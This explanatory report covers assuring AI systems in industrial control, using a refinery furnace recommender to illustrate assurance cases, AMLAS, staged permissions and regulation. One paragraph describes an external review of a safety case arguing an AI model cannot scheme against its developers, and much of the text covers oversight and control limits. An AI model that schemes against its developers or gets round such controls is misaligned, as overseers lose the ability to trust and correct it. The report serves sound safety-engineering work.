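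### Criteria first, then evidence

The American Bureau of Shipping organises this work as claims, evidence and reasoning. Before testing, the team breaks its overall goal into criteria, preferably numerical ones, and decides what evidence would show that the system meets each. After testing, the team uses the evidence to make a statement about each criterion, then uses those statements to support an overall acceptance claim.

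The Bureau suggests four goals as a starting point. The system should meet its own requirements, meet the requirements for checking it, address the relevant hazards, and satisfy the needs of the business. Considering the needs of the business includes asking whether another method would do the job better. For the furnace, ten more thermocouples might be cheaper and easier to trust than a twin.

Suppose the recommender meets every criterion except the one requiring 59 measurements with thick coke. Coke that adds 0.2 °C a day takes 150 days to reach 3 mm, and the furnace runs for about 180 days between cleanings, so only 30 of the 299 measurements were taken with thick coke. Even with no failures among those 30, the failure rate with thick coke could be almost 10%.

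The team can use the Bureau's option of acceptance with limits instead of lowering the criterion after seeing the result. The plant could accept the recommender but forbid fuel increases when the coke is thicker than 3 mm. However, the coke estimate comes from the twin, and a weak burner can make it too low. The plant could therefore add a limit that doesn't depend on the twin, such as forbidding increases more than 150 days after a cleaning.

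The Bureau accepts that a buyer may be unable to inspect a commercial product's code, and lets the buyer consider the product's successful use in other applications. But it warns that this record generally isn't enough by itself for a new use.

### Looking for what would defeat the case

People who write an assurance case usually want the system to pass, so they may collect favourable evidence and stop looking, which is confirmation bias. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this objection as a natural concern, and their method includes several responses to it.

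One is to ask how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false. They recommend weighing evidence with measures such as

weight = (P(e|c) − P(e|not c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|not c))

where P(e|c) is the probability of seeing evidence e if the claim c is true. Suppose the twin agrees with the thermocouples that it used to estimate the coke. A good twin would do so 98% of the time, but tuning would make a bad one do so 95% of the time, so the weight is only 0.03/1.93, or about 0.02. If a good twin would pass the infrared test 90% of the time and a bad one 20%, passing it has a weight of 0.7/1.1, or about 0.64. These probabilities are guesses, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer ratings such as low, medium and high. Even a rough rating shows that a thousand more agreements with the tuned thermocouples would add very little.

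The same question makes claims more precise. Almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if nobody counts the failures along the way. The furnace team should therefore claim that there were 299 successive measurements without a large error, and that there were no others. It should also account for every reading the technicians threw away.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want teams to search for defeaters, which are reasons the case might be wrong. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak for the claim, as when the tests used an earlier version of the software. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. A separate team can write a countercase, an argument that the furnace recommender is unsafe, which needs only one strong defeater to succeed. For example, a repaired burner might leave the twin's prediction 20 °C too low, when the first smaller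 claim allows an error of only 12 °C. The refinery could answer by having an operator inspect the flames every shift and by suspending advice after a burner repair until new measurements agree with the twin. It would then add the defeater and its answer to the case.

Some doubts about a claim will remain. Bloomfield and Rushby consider belief in the claim justified when people know about these doubts, have examined them and have made a conscious decision about each. In the furnace case, one doubt is whether 299 daily measurements count as independent.

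These methods are sensible, but the 2020 paper proposes them without showing that they reduce bad approvals. The ideas had been used in training and research projects, and an evaluation of countercases was still planned. *Understanding* (2026) lists areas where the method needs development, including treating assumptions that are useful but untrue more explicitly. A furnace twin contains many of these, such as the assumption that a curved tube wall is flat.

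Independent reviewers are the other main defence. Bloomfield and Rushby value them but note that they usually arrive late and only occasionally. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows their value. It examined an argument that an AI model lacks the ability to scheme against its developers. The reviewers called the case an excellent practice example but found important gaps when they judged it by the rigour the decision demanded. They attribute the gaps more to the state of the field than to the developer. They also worry that published criticism could discourage companies from sharing their cases, so a refinery should secure the right to an outside review in the purchase contract.

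A manager may ask for a single figure for the engineers' confidence. If they are 95% sure of each of the five smaller claims and the doubts are independent, they are 0.95⁵, or about 77%, sure of them all. If the doubts aren't independent, the figure is still at least 75%, because five doubts of 5% add up to at most 25%. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, which found that all 12 methods it examined for calculating such confidence could give implausible results. They expect their own simpler calculation to do better, but according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), they accept that the absolute figures for high-level claims mean little and are useful only for comparison. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) reports their later view that confidence can't be reduced to one measurement and that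 assessing it requires examining the positive case, the negative case and the remaining doubts. For the furnace, the 77% is most useful as a warning that the engineers should be noticeably less sure of all five claims together than of each one.

### The learned parts

If a neural network estimates how much heat each tube receives, the case needs a section on that network. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work for that section into six stages, each of which produces part of the argument: scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment.

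The second stage turns a requirement for the plant into one for the network. At a peak of 635 °C, the metal is 97 °C hotter than the oil. If the engineers give the network half of the 12 °C allowance, it must not underestimate the heat to a tube by more than about 6%, since 6% of 97 °C is 5.8 °C. Without this step, developers might minimise the average error over all tubes and never check the hottest one.

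In the AMLAS method, people who did not develop the network verify it, and the team repeats the deployment stage for every update. The plant also has to monitor the assumptions behind the tests while the system runs. Hawkins and colleagues allow lighter requirements where another component provides a backup, but they want the assessment to include human weaknesses such as automation bias. An operator who approves every proposal should therefore not count as a backup that justifies lighter requirements for the network.

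AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes that the plant has already set the right safety requirements. It also focuses on models that developers train in advance on labelled examples. Controllers that learn by trial and error, like Yokogawa's, can use parts of it, mainly those on requirements and data. The process produces considerable paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system for cars, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence. Even with all 34, the safety case is not strong if the network's data include no cases of thick coke.

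### Permission in three steps

A plant can grant authority gradually and demand more evidence at each step. The table gives a possible scheme for the furnace, with invented limits.

| | Silent running | Advisory mode | Bounded closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry evidence | Code checks, replay of past incidents, proof that the software can only read data | The assurance case, acceptance tests, operators' results with planted errors | A complete run between cleanings in advisory mode, live trials, tests of every fallback, outside review |
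| Authority | None, and operators don't see the output | At most 2% more fuel per proposal, with a predicted peak of up to 635 °C | Increases of up to 1% an hour and 3% a day, within the same peak limit |
| Fallback | Disconnect the software | Keep the present setpoint and follow the manual procedure | Ordinary automatic control, then manual operation |
| Approver | Control-systems engineer | Operations manager | Site manager, with written agreement from the process-safety engineer |
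| Reasons to withdraw | It slows the control network or tries to write to it | A measured peak above 650 °C, a drift alarm, an overdue flame inspection or an unapproved software change | Any of those, one dangerous change, or a rise in trip demands |

The closed-loop limit on fuel changes is daily because the infrared measurement is daily. If the engineers are sure that 1% more fuel adds at most 3 °C, then the 3% allowed in a day adds at most 9 °C. A recommender that starts from a measured 635 °C and makes only bad changes could heat the metal to 644 °C before the next measurement reveals the problem. The fuel controller has to enforce the limit because a faulty recommender might exceed it.

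Operating history helps with the last step. If the system runs for 180 days without making a dangerous proposal, and technicians test an independent trip monthly, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous proposals that get past the trip is about 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, though the plant still has to track tube life.

Withdrawing permission should be easier than granting it. Any operator should be able to switch the recommender off without asking, and the software should switch itself off when a check fails. Only the named approver should be able to turn it back on, and only after somebody has written down the cause. Otherwise a system near a threshold might repeatedly turn itself off and on.

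The plant also has to decide how much authority to withdraw from the system when something fails. If the closed-loop connection fails but the advice is still sound, advisory mode is a reasonable fallback. If the twin is in doubt, the recommender should go back to silent running, since operators may not catch its errors.

Holding the last fuel setpoint is safe only if the ordinary controls reduce the fuel when the feed falls, and the manual procedure works only if operators still practise it.

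### Who approves, and what counts as a change

The American Bureau of Shipping gives the final decision to what it calls a technical authority, who may be one person or several. Other people test the system and recommend acceptance, and the technical authority also considers matters outside the tests. One person may hold several roles, including one in development, which may be practical for a low-risk model. But the person who approves closed-loop control of a furnace shouldn't be someone whose project needs that approval to succeed. The supplier can provide evidence, but it can't know which risks the plant has accepted.

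Process plants already have a procedure for such decisions, called management of change. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process-safety rule requires refineries to follow it. Before changing a process's technology, equipment or procedures, an employer must consider the technical basis, the effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last, and who must authorise it. The employer must also train workers before the change starts. The rule doesn't single out AI, but giving software control of the fuel setpoint would very probably count as a change.

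For models and twins, the American Bureau of Shipping recommends procedures for recognising a change, assessing its impact, and approving, implementing and documenting it. The impact assessment should establish whether the change makes the model more critical. A new sensor, database format or operating procedure can be such a change even if the model itself has not been altered. Because a twin keeps updating itself, the Bureau also wants the technical authority to revisit its acceptance at regular intervals, and for the furnace, each cleaning is a natural time to do so.

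A plant needs to separate routine advice from changes to the permission itself. A recommender that makes one proposal an hour produces about 720 a month, too many for a committee to review. The committee should approve the limits, and the operator can approve individual proposals within them. Wider limits, a retrained model or a new fallback would go back to the committee. A proposal to postpone a tube inspection by a year is rare and serious enough to need a full review each time.

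### What is law and what is advice

The high-risk category of the EU's AI Act (2024) includes AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of such systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation, and design for logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Organisations that use the systems must assign competent overseers, monitor operation and suspend use if a serious risk appears. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

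Oil refining isn't on that list, so this category wouldn't cover the furnace recommender. A similar recommender in a power station might be covered if its failure could endanger people, but one that only schedules fuel purchases would not be.

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023) is also law and is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess machine-learning components that perform safety functions and whose behaviour evolves. Someone who later modifies a machine substantially, even only through software, can take on the manufacturer's duties. This could include a factory that adds a learned controller to a robot or a press.

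Medicines manufacturers and inspectors in the EU use a guide to good manufacturing practice. In July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on a draft annex to the guide on AI, Annex 22. Under the draft, manufacturers would set acceptance criteria before testing a model, and test it on independent data. The criteria would require the model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces.

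British nuclear sites have had staged permission for much longer. Condition 22 of the standard site licence legally requires operators to control any modification that may affect safety and to classify it by safety significance. They must divide the modification into stages where appropriate, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation can forbid them to start the next stage without its consent. The condition isn't specific to AI, but it would suit a move from advisory mode to closed-loop control.

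Voluntary guidance issued in December 2025 by CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, with seven other agencies, covers AI in operational technology, the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes. The agencies advise operators to test first on dedicated equipment, then on realistic systems outside production, including real control hardware, and finally in production. They advise limiting how much AI actively controls without a person involved, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. They also advise operators to set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to non-AI control, and to plan how to bypass a failed system.

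The agencies also want contracts that let operators disable AI features and require suppliers to report signs that their AI can give improper advice. They say people remain ultimately responsible for safety.

Their worked example is weaker than these principles. It sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs for software meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. But it gives no figure for how many failures the software must catch, and the only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early. A plant that copied the example could approve software that regularly misses failures.

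### Models that learn or vary

The rules differ most on models that keep learning or can give different answers to the same input. In February 2026, van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, in *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, demanded "deterministic validated actions given identical operational states". Van Schalkwyk works for the software company XMPro, and the article is an industry position. According to its disclaimer, it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the Digital Twin Consortium, an industry group.

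| Text | Status | Position on learning or varying models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, with the relevant duties postponed to December 2027 | Allows learning after deployment, but developers must control harmful feedback; changes planned in the first assessment don't require a new one |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Law, due to apply from January 2027 | Allows evolving behaviour in safety functions after independent assessment |
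| Draft EU Annex 22 | Consultation draft of July 2025 | Excludes learning during use, varying outputs and language models from critical uses |
| UK nuclear site licence, condition 22 | Legally binding | No specific rule for AI, but requires control of each modification that may affect safety |
| CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate | Voluntary guidance | Allow updates with repeated validation; language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" |
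| Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley | Industry position | Same state, same validated action; learned improvements only through a controlled release |

Determinism lets engineers repeat a decision after an incident, and it means a test result still applies when the same conditions recur. But a deterministic twin can still be wrong, for example by mistaking a weak burner for thin coke every time.

Ensuring that the same state always leads to the same action is also harder than it looks. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley want a separate check between a proposal and its execution, which is a good safeguard. But a language model given identical data might propose 1% more fuel on one run and 2% on the next, and a fixed check would pass both if they were within the limits. The plant would also have to make the choice of proposal deterministic, for instance by having an ordinary optimiser choose the number and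 using the language model only to explain it.

For a system whose mistakes can hurt people, freezing the model between approved releases seems the safer default, because the evidence then applies to the software that is running. The furnace twin needs an exception, since it becomes wrong within weeks if it can't update its coke estimate. The plant can test the twin with estimates from 0 to 4 mm, then let the estimate change within that range and treat any other change to the model as a new release.
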